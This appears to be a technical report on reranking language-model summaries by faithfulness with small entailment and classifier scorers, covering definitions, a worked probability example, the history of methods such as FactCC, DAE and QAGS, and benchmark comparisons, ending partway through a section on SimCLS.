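# Reranking summaries from large language models by faithfulness with small classifiers

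## How one summary is chosen from several

Reranking by faithfulness is a method for making machine-written summaries more reliable. A language model writes several summaries of the same document. A second, much smaller model then rates how well the document supports each one, and the user gets only the highest-rated summary. Researchers first tried this in 2019 on summarisation systems far weaker than today's, but it also applies to large language models.

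In this report, the *source* is the document being summarized, the *generator* is the model that writes the summaries, and each summary is a *candidate*. The *scorer* is the small model that rates the candidates. *Reranking* means ordering the finished candidates by the scorer's ratings and keeping the top one.

### Faithfulness, truth and coverage

A summary is *faithful* when the source supports every statement in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a BBC article about the race for mayor of London. The article said that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination, that Labour's Sadiq Khan was likely to be the main rival, and that the current mayor, Boris Johnson, would step down the next year. One system's summary was "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which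 the article supports. Another system wrote about "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but nothing in it supports the claim that Khan had been mayor. Because the sentence is fluent and on topic, a user who hasn't read the article is unlikely to notice the error.

Maynez and colleagues call this an intrinsic error, because the system has misused material from the source. An extrinsic error adds material that the source lacks, as when a third system gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel. Paraphrases of the source and conclusions that follow from it count as neither.

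A summary can be true without being faithful to its source. A fourth system put the year 2016 in its summary, which is correct but does not appear in the article. A faithful summary can also be false if it repeats a mistake in the source. Researchers disagree about how much true additions matter. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they improve the summary, though they found that over 90% of the extrinsic additions in their study were wrong. A scorer that can check a summary only against its source cannot separate the correct additions from the wrong ones.

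Faithfulness also differs from coverage. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) defines coverage as the share of the source's key points that the summary contains, and faithfulness as the share of the summary's points that the source supports. If a source makes five key points and a summary contains three of them plus one unsupported claim, the summary's coverage is 3/5 and its faithfulness is 3/4. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of evaluation methods, counts omissions as a failure of faithfulness too. The narrower sense is more useful for reranking, because a tool that measures one property well may measure the other poorly. Ri and colleagues built 370 test summaries with known scores and found that the ratings of AlignScore, an automatic checker, correlated at 0.65 with faithfulness but only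 0.26 with coverage. A system that selects on faithfulness alone can therefore favour a short, safe summary that leaves out most of the source.

### Generating, scoring and selecting

*Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) divides reranking into three steps: generating candidate summaries, scoring them, and reordering them.

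The generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of turning those probabilities into text. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which yields a single summary. Beam search keeps the *k* most probable partial summaries at every step and finishes with *k* complete ones. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9, so repeated runs give different summaries.

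Random sampling produces more variety than beam search, but the average candidate may be worse. Wan and colleagues had annotators rate summaries of 200 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The annotators found no factual error in 43.5% of the beam-search summaries and 32% of the sampled ones. On a second news collection, CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 98% and 81.5%. The generator was BART-large, which has 406 million parameters, so the size of the gap may be different for current generators.

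The same study shows why a separate scorer is useful. As Wan and colleagues widened the beam, the best faithfulness score among the candidates rose clearly, but the score of the generator's top-ranked candidate rose only slightly. The candidates included more faithful summaries than the one ranked first by the generator's own probabilities.

Many scorers are entailment models, also called natural language inference (NLI) models, which are classifiers that estimate whether one text follows from another. The model takes the source as the premise and the candidate summary as the hypothesis, and its output includes a probability that the source supports the summary. A common approach for longer summaries is to score each sentence and combine the results. *Faithful by Design* (2026), which covers 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by large language models, defines a summary's faithfulness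 score as the fraction of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

How the source is given to the scorer matters as much as how the sentence scores are combined. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) first gave an entailment model only the opening 800 characters of each source, although the median source was 3,458 characters long. The model separated faithful from unfaithful summaries barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.567, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then split each source into chunks, scored every summary sentence against every chunk, kept each sentence's best score and averaged those scores. This raised the same model's result to 0.683, which is still weak.

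The model in that study has 184 million parameters and rates about four candidates a second on a laptop processor when it makes a single pass over each. It is an encoder, a network that converts text into numbers for a classifier but does not write text. Other scorers are broadly similar in size. The best model in *MiniCheck* (2024) has 770 million parameters, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists a 439-megabyte weights file for HHEM-2.1-Open, a scorer from the company Vectara. Generators can be far larger. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, activates 49 billion parameters. That is over 250 times as many as the laptop scorer has. A scorer can also be a linear model, which multiplies a few input numbers by learned weights and adds them up. Wan and colleagues used one to combine four existing faithfulness metrics into a single rating,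 fitting the weights to human judgments. The linear model is tiny, but the metrics it combines are often neural networks.

Selection then follows one rule. Write x for the source, y₁ to y_N for the N candidates, and s for the scorer:

y* = argmax s(x, yᵢ)

"Argmax" means the candidate with the highest score. This is pointwise scoring, in which the scorer rates each candidate on its own. A pairwise scorer estimates which of two candidates is better.

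Only the order of the scores within one source affects the choice, so a scorer that rates every candidate too high by the same amount still makes the same selections. A scorer can look accurate across a whole dataset because it separates easy sources from hard ones, but this doesn't help it choose among candidates for one source. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured this effect with a checker that scored AI agents' attempts to repair software. The checker's area under the ROC curve was 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

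The *oracle* is the result that a perfect scorer would get from the same candidates. No reranker can do better, because reranking only selects from summaries the generator has already written. Soetedjo and colleagues report that on CNN/DailyMail, with sampled candidates, summaries from ordinary decoding averaged 39.4 on FIZZ, an automatic factuality metric. Selecting with a different metric, FENICE, raised the average to 55.8, while the oracle reached 84.2. This oracle is perfect only as measured by FIZZ, so the true room for improvement could be smaller or larger.

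### A worked example with an imperfect scorer

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each candidate is faithful with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The scorer rates each candidate pass or fail, and it passes 90% of faithful candidates and 30% of unfaithful ones. The system shows a random passing candidate, or a random candidate if none passes. This is the argmax rule with a two-valued score and random tie-breaking.

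If 80 of 100 candidates are faithful, and 72 of those pass along with 6 of the 20 unfaithful ones, then 78 candidates pass in total. Of these, 72 (92.3%) are faithful. Of the 22 that fail, 8 (36.4%) are faithful.

With N candidates, the chance that all of them fail is 0.22ᴺ. The probability that the user gets a faithful summary is therefore

P(N) = (1 − 0.22ᴺ) × 72/78 + 0.22ᴺ × 8/22

With one candidate, the formula gives 80%. With two, the chance that both fail is 4.84%, so the result is 0.9516 × 0.923 + 0.0484 × 0.364, or 89.6%. With four, the chance that all fail is only 0.23%, and the result is 92.2%. More candidates can only reduce this already small chance, so the result approaches 92.3% but never exceeds it. A perfect scorer with the same four candidates picks an unfaithful one only when all four are unfaithful, so its success rate is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

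Iyengar proves a general version of this result. If a candidate is accepted with probability *s*, and is both correct and accepted with probability *a*, the success rate with N candidates is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), which has a ceiling of a/s. Iyengar counts it as a failure when no candidate is accepted, so the formula gives 87.8% instead of 89.6% for two candidates, but the ceiling is the same 92.3%.

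That ceiling depends mainly on how many unfaithful candidates the scorer passes. If the scorer passed every faithful candidate but still passed 30% of the unfaithful ones, the ceiling would rise only to 80/86, or 93.0%. If it kept passing 90% of the faithful candidates but passed only 10% of the unfaithful ones, the ceiling would be 72/74, or 97.3%. Wrongly rejecting some faithful summaries does little harm as long as other faithful candidates remain.

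Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in computer programming, where models write programs until one passes a set of tests. Some faulty programs pass, and more attempts do not make a passing program any more likely to be correct. More attempts can also make results worse. When the researchers penalized each faulty program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and programs that pass on hard problems are more likely to be faulty. The invented example leaves out this effect because it makes every source equally difficult.

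When scores are finely graded, the reliability of the very highest scores limits how well selection can work. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that picking the answer one strong scorer rated highest gave 86–93% correct answers, against about 81% for choosing among answers that language-model judges had accepted. On graduate-level science questions, the same scorer reached only about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. A scorer's results on one kind of text are therefore a poor guide to how well it will select on another.

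### When candidates share an error

The example assumes that each candidate's faithfulness is independent of the others'. At the opposite extreme, the generator makes the same mistake every time, so all candidates are faithful for 80% of sources and none is for the other 20%. A randomly chosen candidate is still faithful 80% of the time, but reranking can't improve on that with any number of candidates or any scorer, including the oracle.

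A middle case is more realistic. Suppose that for 10% of sources every candidate is unfaithful, while for the rest each candidate is independently faithful with probability 8/9. On average, 80% of candidates are again faithful. The table compares this case with the original example, using the same scorer.

| Candidates | Independent errors: scorer | Independent errors: oracle | Some shared errors: scorer | Some shared errors: oracle |
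|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 96.0% | 85.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 99.8% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Ceiling | 92.3% | 100% | 86.4% | 90.0% |

Shared errors of this kind are common in other tasks. In Iyengar's data, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average mathematics problem in 27% of attempts. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. They did so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined factual questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in all of 15 random samples. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many of these repeated errors, or slightly more. Neither study measured summaries. A model that is given the source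 text may repeat errors less often, or it may misread the same awkward sentence every time.

Errors that recur across samples also weaken methods that treat agreement between samples as a sign of correctness. Tan and colleagues found that one such method did roughly as well as guessing on these errors, or worse. A scorer that compares each candidate with the source avoids this weakness, but it still needs at least one faithful candidate.

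One remedy is to draw candidates from two different generators, and the evidence for it is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. But two models can give different wrong answers to the same question, and for reranking it matters more whether either of them is right. Iyengar found much more overlap on that measure, with a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems. Mixing the two models' answers raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if their errors were independent.

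## 2018–2022: from general entailment models to classifiers trained on summary errors

In 2018 the leading summarization systems wrote fluent news summaries, but many contained statements that the article did not support. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how many in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019). They paid crowd workers to check, sentence by sentence, the summaries that three systems had written for the same 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Two systems from 2018 had made at least one unfaithful statement in 25% and 26% of their summaries, compared with 8% for a 2017 system that copied more of the article's wording. Many errors came from joining the subject of one clause to the verb of another. In one summary, Prince George was due to give birth, whereas in the article the Duchess was giving birth and George was becoming an older brother.

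Falke and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by reranking summaries with existing entailment models. These models were trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, two collections of several hundred thousand sentence pairs in which people had marked whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The best models came close to human accuracy on both. If that accuracy carried over to summaries, reranking would need no new training data.

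### The first reranking trial

The entailment models compared one sentence with another, so Falke and colleagues needed a rule for scoring a whole summary. Write d for a sentence of the source x, and h₁ to hₙ for the sentences of a candidate y. If N(d, h) is the model's probability that d entails h, the candidate's score is

s(x, y) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max_d N(d, hⱼ)

Faujdar and Kadvani later used the same rule with chunks of the source instead of sentences. The rule takes the maximum over source sentences because one supporting sentence is enough, then averages over summary sentences because each of them needs support.

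Both steps can go wrong. A summary sentence that correctly combines facts from two source sentences may score low because neither entails it alone. Averaging can also hide an error. Suppose one candidate's three sentences score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20, and another's score 0.65 each. The first candidate wins with an average of 0.70, although its last sentence is probably false. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, consider taking the lowest sentence score instead, which would select the second candidate here.

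For the trial, Falke and colleagues chose one of the 2018 systems as the generator because its version of beam search gives more varied candidates. They took 200 articles, drew five candidates for each from a beam of 100, and had crowd workers label all 1,000 summaries. The comparison uses only the 107 articles whose candidates included both faithful and unfaithful summaries, since no scorer could change the result for the others.

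The team compared five entailment models. Four were older network designs: decomposable attention, shortcut-stacked encoders, ESIM and InferSent. The fifth was BERT, an encoder that Google had pretrained on a large body of text and the team fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

| Who orders the candidates | Unfaithful summary ranked first | Articles improved | Articles made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 42.1% | – | – |
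| Random choice | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

Two of the models did worse than the generator's own ranking, and one of those did no better than random choice. ESIM and InferSent produced small net gains, but each spoiled nearly as many choices as it corrected. Only BERT clearly helped, correcting 25 choices and spoiling 10. If its reranking had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Even so, two thirds of the original errors remained.

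Falke and colleagues then ran a final test on 100 new articles, again with crowd workers checking the results. They did not yet have the fine-tuned BERT model, so they used ESIM. The share of unfaithful summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

This result is weak evidence against reranking. ESIM improved the choice for 11 articles and worsened it for 14, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 70% of the time. The test found no visible benefit from ESIM and leaves open whether BERT would have helped. ESIM also now chose from all 100 candidates in the beam instead of five, which made it more likely that an unfaithful summary would receive a very high score.

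### How word overlap misled the models

Falke and colleagues built a simpler test from the labelled data, using single sentences instead of whole summaries. It has 373 source sentences, each with two summary sentences about the same content, one faithful and one unfaithful. A model misorders a pair if it gives the unfaithful sentence a probability at least as high as the faithful one's. Guessing would misorder 50% of the pairs, and crowd workers misordered 16.1%. ESIM misordered 32.4% and BERT 35.9%, although BERT had been much better than ESIM at choosing whole summaries.

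One pair concerns the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser. According to the source sentence, a home built for Fraser and his wife Tamie had opened for inspection a day after his sudden death. The faithful summary sentence says that the home was built for the couple, while the unfaithful one reads "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". The error is obvious to a person, but all five models gave the unfaithful sentence a probability of at least 96%. InferSent gave it 99% and the faithful sentence only 34%. BERT was the only model to score the faithful sentence higher, giving it 99% and the unfaithful one 96%.

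Both summary sentences can be made by deleting words from the source sentence and keeping the rest in order, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment cannot tell them apart. Falke and colleagues point out that entailment models were already known to rely on this shortcut. It works reasonably well when many of the false statements use different words from the premise, but it fails on summaries because the generator builds both true and false sentences from the words of the source. Falke and colleagues also suspected that a difference in genre contributed, since the models had not trained on newspaper text.

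### Adding a scorer to the generator's probability

Falke and colleagues let the scorer alone decide. Another system from the same year kept the generator's opinion as part of the decision. Gabriel, Bosselut and colleagues (2019), in *Co-opNet*, had a small GPT-2 model write ten candidate abstracts from the introduction of a scientific paper. A second network, which they call a discriminator, then rated each candidate. The system chose the candidate with the highest value of

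δ_gen × Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) + δ_disc × Σᵤ P_adj(sᵤ, sᵤ₋₁)

The first sum adds the generator's log-probabilities for the candidate's tokens wᵢ. The second adds the discriminator's ratings for each pair of neighbouring sentences sᵤ₋₁ and sᵤ. The weights δ_gen and δ_disc were both 0.5. An abstract has a hundred or more tokens but only a handful of sentence pairs, so the generator's sum has far more terms, and equal weights do not guarantee equal influence.

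Gabriel and colleagues trained the discriminator in this system to tell whether two sentences are adjacent in a real abstract. It measured how well a text flows, not how faithful it is, and did not take the introduction as input. Specialists in language processing compared 34 of the reranked abstracts with abstracts from the same generator without the discriminator. They preferred the reranked abstract for its flow in 64.2% of judgments and the other in 26.4%.

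A later version of the paper adds a factuality discriminator trained on scientific claims. Crowd workers found the abstracts it selected more factual than the generator's in 32.2% of judgments and less factual in 27.5%. For the flow discriminator, the figures were 30.4% and 23.0%. These gaps are small, come from about 50 abstracts, and give no evidence that the factuality discriminator was better at selecting factual abstracts. Co-opNet is an early example of using a composite score, but the evidence that it improves faithfulness is weak.

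### Making training data out of errors

If general entailment data did not prepare a model for summaries, the obvious remedy was to train it on summaries with labelled errors, but human labels were expensive. Falke and colleagues had nine crowd workers check each summary in their evaluation, because smaller groups agreed less well with expert judgments. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues also tried crowdsourcing in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), but found the labels too unreliable to use. They labelled about 1,400 summary sentences themselves for development and testing, and generated their training data with rules.

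Their method starts with a sentence copied from a news article, so the sentence is faithful to the article. Translating it into another language and back gives a reworded version that should still be faithful. A program then creates unfaithful versions by adding or removing a negation, or by swapping a name, number or pronoun for another. For an article that said snow was predicted for Atlanta "later in the weekend", the training set pairs the article with the original sentence, labelled consistent, and with a version in which snow "wasn't predicted", labelled inconsistent. In another example, the program replaces the name of Charlton coach Guy Luzon with "Bordeaux". The researchers chose these changes because wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common mistakes they had seen in real summaries.

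This procedure produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them inconsistent, at almost no cost. FactCC is a BERT model trained on these examples. It takes the whole article and one summary sentence as input, so it can combine evidence from several parts of the article. On 503 sentences from real summaries, its balanced accuracy was 74.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful examples, so guessing gives 50%. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI reached only 51.5% on the same test.

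One weakness of rule-made errors is that they cover only the mistakes someone has thought to program. Most of FactCC's remaining failures involved violations of common sense, which people notice easily but can't turn into rules for altering sentences. Goyal and Durrett (2020) tested this weakness in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* by training a model on sentences in which a program had swapped words of the same part of speech. The model was 98.5% accurate on new swaps but only 71.6% accurate on text from a paraphrase generator. It accepted just 29.6% of the grammatical links in sentences with correctly substituted synonyms, although all of those links were labelled "entailed". A scorer that rejects correct synonyms this often would favour candidates that copy the source.

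The second weakness is that an altered sentence often looks odd. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognize the inconsistent sentences in FactCC's data without showing it the articles, and it was right 82.2% of the time. A sentence that has a city's name where a coach's should be looks wrong whatever the article says, so a model can do well in training without learning to compare the summary with its source.

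Falsesum, a method from Utama and colleagues, uses a language model to write more natural errors. It starts from a news article and a sentence from its human-written summary. A program extracts short phrases from both, such as who did something and what they did, and blanks out parts of the summary sentence. The researchers train a T5 model to fill the blanks with the right phrases from a shuffled list. To produce an error, they remove the right phrases from the list so that the model has to use wrong ones. In one example, the original sentence is "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges." With the judges and their plea missing from the list, the model writes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." The article is paired with the original sentence as a positive example and with the new sentence as a negative one. The model can also invent material that the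 article lacks if the researchers hide the right phrases during training as well.

The same classifier, still without the article, spotted Falsesum's errors only 69.4% of the time. More natural errors come with less certain labels, however. Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the sentences labelled false and found that 14% of those built from the article's own phrases were actually consistent with the article, as were 19% of those with invented material. Even so, a RoBERTa model (a retrained version of BERT) averaged 74.2% over four tests when 100,000 Falsesum examples were added to MultiNLI, compared with 69.0% for the same number of FactCC examples.

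Both datasets come from CNN/DailyMail, so classifiers trained on them may not work as well on other kinds of summary. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports that FactCC performs worse when researchers fine-tune it on one summary dataset and apply it to another. From 2023, researchers could use large language models to label real summaries instead.

### Labelling single grammatical links

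A label for a whole sentence does not show a model where the error is. Goyal and Durrett therefore labeled the links between words that a dependency parser produces. The parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and names the relation, such as subject or object. Their model, DAE (dependency arc entailment), estimates whether the source supports each link in a summary. A sentence's score is the average over its links. Taking the lowest link score gave very unstable results, although strictly one unsupported link should be enough to make a sentence unfaithful.

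Labeling thousands of such links by hand would be hard, so Goyal and Durrett derived the labels from a paraphrase generator that wrote ten versions of each input sentence. They assumed that the lowest-ranked versions in the beam were the most likely to contain errors. In those versions, they labeled a link as supported if it also appeared in the input or in a reference paraphrase. They left it unlabeled if it also appeared only in the generator's top version, and labeled all other links as unsupported.

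Suppose the input is "The committee rejected the mayor's plan", and a version near the bottom of the beam is "The mayor rejected the committee's plan". The words are the same, and both sentences link "rejected" to its object "plan", so that link is supported. But the links that make "mayor" the subject of "rejected" and "committee" the owner of the plan are new, so both get the label unsupported. The models in the Malcolm Fraser example had failed on this type of error.

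The automatic labels agreed with the researchers' own on 82% of the links in 100 sentence pairs. Many of the mistakes were synonyms that the rule had marked as unsupported. Despite these mistakes, Goyal and Durrett's model trained on link labels ordered 83.6% of Falke and colleagues' 373 pairs correctly, compared with 73.9% for a model trained on whole-sentence labels from the same paraphrase data.

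The links that DAE scores do not mark negation or quantities, so the encoder must pick these up from context. DAE also ignores coverage, like any scorer that measures faithfulness alone. It gives a high score to a fragment such as "In the morning" if those words are in the source, even when the summary leaves out everything that happened that morning.

### Question answering and harder entailment data

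Two other approaches did not train on artificial summary errors. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced one of them, QAGS, which uses two models trained on question-answering data. One model writes questions about the summary, and the other answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average overlap between the two answers across 20 questions.

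The training data contain no summaries. Each example for the first model consists of a CNN article, an answer taken from it, and a question that a person wrote. Given a report of a stabbing and the answer "a large knife", the model would learn to write something like "What did the attacker have?" The second model learns from Wikipedia passages paired with questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer.

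Wang and colleagues apply QAGS to a summary of an article about the 2019 attack near London Bridge. The question about the attacker's name gets the answer "Usman Khan" from the article and "Faisal Khan" from the summary. The question about the location gets "Fishmongers' Hall" from the article and "Cambridge University building" from the summary. QAGS finds both errors and shows which words are responsible. But it compares answers by the words they share, so the wrong name still gets half credit for "Khan". Correct answers can also get no credit if they are worded differently. In a report about mummified birds, "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary were both right but had no words in common.

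Wrong answers were a bigger problem. When the researchers checked 400 questions about XSum summaries, they found that the model had answered 32.5% of them incorrectly from the article. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the scores correlated with human judgments at 0.55, nearly twice as well as the next best automatic metric. On XSum, where summaries reword the article more, the correlation was only 0.17.

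Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, kept Falke and colleagues' original idea and looked for better entailment data. They used Adversarial NLI, a collection of 162,865 training examples that people wrote to fool existing models. Each writer saw a passage, usually from Wikipedia, and tried to write a statement that the current model would misjudge. For example, the passage might be "The bridge opened in 1932, three years after its designer died", and the statement "The designer attended the opening of the bridge". The statement contradicts the passage but shares most of its words, so a model that relies on word overlap may accept it. The writers needed 5.7 attempts on average for each verified example. The collection grew in three rounds of increasing difficulty.

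Training on this data after MultiNLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the 373 pairs from 78.6% to 82.6%. BERT also improved by 4 points, and XLNet, another encoder, by 1.6. The benefit depends on the model reading one sentence at a time. When Utama and colleagues gave whole articles to a RoBERTa model trained on both collections, it ranked a faithful summary first for only 55.8% of Falke and colleagues' 107 articles, compared with 57.9% for the generator's own ranking.

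### Results on the same 373 pairs

Many researchers reused Falke and colleagues' 373 pairs, so their results are roughly comparable. Falsesum is missing from the table because Utama and colleagues did not run it on this test.

| Scorer | Trained on | Pairs ordered correctly | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50.0% | Falke and colleagues |
| BERT, first version | MultiNLI | 64.1% | Falke and colleagues |
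| ESIM | SNLI | 67.6% | Falke and colleagues |
| FactCC | Rule-made errors | 70.0% | Kryściński and colleagues |
| BERT, retrained | MultiNLI | 71.3% | Barrantes and Herudek |
| QAGS | Questions and answers | 72.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| Share of links also in the source | No training | 74.8% | Goyal and Durrett |
| BERT | MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI | 75.3% | Barrantes and Herudek |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | 78.6% | Barrantes and Herudek |
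| XLNet | MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI | 81.0% | Barrantes and Herudek |
| ELECTRA | MultiNLI | 82.0% | Goyal and Durrett |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI | 82.6% | Barrantes and Herudek |
| DAE, using ELECTRA | Labelled links | 83.6% | Goyal and Durrett |
| Crowd workers | – | 83.9% | Falke and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (2023) | No special training | 85.2% | Luo and colleagues |

The choice of encoder made more difference than the choice of training data. With MultiNLI alone, replacing BERT with ELECTRA added more than ten points. FactCC, despite its million training examples, did slightly worse than a BERT model that Barrantes and Herudek had trained on MultiNLI. FactCC had looked better in 2019 because Falke and colleagues' BERT model scored only 64.1%. Barrantes and Herudek could not explain why their version did so much better. An untrained rule that counts the grammatical links a summary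 shares with its source also beat FactCC and QAGS.

DAE leads an ELECTRA model trained on MultiNLI by 1.6 points, or about six pairs. On a test this size, sampling error alone gives each score near 80% a margin of about ±4 points, so the order among the top few scorers is uncertain.

The figure for people is not a ceiling either, because it measures how well crowd workers reproduced other crowd workers' labels, some of which are doubtful. Barrantes and Herudek print a pair of sentences about the French politician Nicolas Sarkozy, in which one has the alliance winning "the departmental elections" and the other "departmental elections". The first is labelled faithful and the second unfaithful, though it is hard to see a difference in meaning. RoBERTa lost a point for strongly preferring the second. The model also made real errors, such as mistaking a man called Saleh, who had described a masked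 militant, for the militant.

The last row comes from Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*. They gave ChatGPT the source sentence and both summary sentences in one prompt and asked which was more consistent. ChatGPT ranked about five more pairs correctly than the crowd workers did. The other automatic scorers had a harder task, because each rated the two sentences separately. ChatGPT is also much larger than any of them, so it is only a historical comparison for reranking with a small classifier.

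### Why classification accuracy does not predict ranking accuracy

Falke and colleagues had already noticed that the best entailment models were not always the best at reranking. The shortcut-stacked encoder scored 73.7% on MultiNLI and InferSent scored 70.3%. But reranking with the shortcut-stacked encoder selected worse summaries than the generator's own ranking did, while reranking with InferSent selected slightly better ones.

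Goyal and Durrett saw the same thing within a single model. They trained ELECTRA on MultiNLI and tested it at intervals on both MultiNLI and the 373 pairs. Its accuracy on MultiNLI rose steadily, while its accuracy on the pairs fluctuated from one test to the next. The version that ordered the pairs best did so better than DAE ever did, but it was not the version with the highest MultiNLI accuracy, so a developer following the usual practice of keeping the version that scores highest on the benchmark would have discarded it. DAE was steadier, and its accuracy on links was a more useful guide to its accuracy on pairs.

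QAGS shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues replaced its question-answering model with stronger ones, raising the model's score on a standard test from 76 to 84 out of 100, but QAGS's correlation with human judgments of CNN/DailyMail summaries fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

The gap is also large when the classification task is about summaries. Luo and colleagues give results for four scorers on the pairs and on a second test, in which the scorer has to decide whether whole summaries from Falke and colleagues' study are consistent with their articles.

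| Scorer | Pairs ordered correctly | Balanced accuracy on whole summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI | 78.3% | 57.6% |
| DAE | 83.6% | 63.4% |
| ChatGPT, simple prompt | 85.2% | 63.3% |

FactCC is far behind on the sentence pairs but level with the best scorers on whole summaries. RoBERTa beats FactCC on the pairs but loses to it on whole summaries. Text length explains some of this, since the pairs contain single sentences and the other test contains full articles. Prompting also affects accuracy, as ChatGPT's balanced accuracy rose to 74.3% when Luo and colleagues asked it to reason step by step.

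Classification also differs from reranking in that it depends on which side of a fixed threshold each score falls, while reranking depends only on the order of the scores. In the Malcolm Fraser example, BERT rated the faithful sentence at 99% and the unfaithful one at 96%. With a threshold of 50%, it wrongly accepted the unfaithful sentence but still ranked the pair correctly. Barrantes and Herudek found that in about two thirds of the pairs their best model misordered, the faithful sentence's probability was more than 90% of the unfaithful one's. Such near-ties have little effect on classification, because both sentences usually fall on the same side of the threshold, but in reranking they determine which summary the user sees.

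In an example from Luo and colleagues, an article reported that people on welfare payments provided half of the income of a company called Radio Rentals, but a summary left out "half of". ChatGPT judged this summary consistent when evaluating it alone. When also given the correct version, it chose the correct one and cited the missing words as the reason.

Better classification improved ranking somewhat when Utama and colleagues tested it on the original 107 articles with five candidates each. On FactCC's hand-labelled test, the model trained with Falsesum had a balanced accuracy of 83.5%, almost ten points above the same model trained with FactCC's data. On the 107 articles, it ranked a faithful summary first 72.9% of the time, against 67.3% for the model trained with FactCC's data, a difference of six articles. It ranked a faithful summary first for only one more article than Falke and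 colleagues' BERT model had in 2019, but it processed each candidate in a single pass, while the BERT model compared every summary sentence with every sentence of the source.

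## 2021–2023: scoring candidates singly and in pairs

The scorers in the previous section learned from sentence pairs, artificial errors or questions, and were applied to a generator's real candidates only to choose among them. From 2021, several teams trained rerankers on the candidates themselves. A generator writes many summaries of each article in a large dataset, a program grades every summary, and a small model learns to predict which summaries have higher grades without information about how the program calculated them.

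The grade was usually ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written reference summary of the same article. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Scores run from 0 to 100. CNN/DailyMail has 287,113 training articles with references, so a program can grade millions of candidates without human labelling. A user's new document has no reference, so the system needs a trained scorer.

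A summary can resemble its reference without being faithful to the article, and references contain errors too. *SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) includes an article about roadside litter that quotes "former Poet Laureate Sir Andrew Motion". The reference calls him "Poet Laureate", without "former". A candidate that made the same mistake would score slightly higher on ROUGE than one that got the title right.

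A generator writes unusually good summaries of articles whose reference summaries it was trained on, so a reranker trained on those outputs is unprepared for the weaker ones it will score later. To avoid this, Ravaut and colleagues split the training articles in half, trained one copy of the generator on each half, and had each copy write candidates for the half it had not seen.

### Three designs

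Liu and Liu (2021), in *SimCLS*, used the simplest input. An encoder, RoBERTa, reads the source x and a candidate y separately and turns each into a list of numbers, H(x) and H(y). The candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is highest when they point the same way:

s(x, y) = cos(H(x), H(y))

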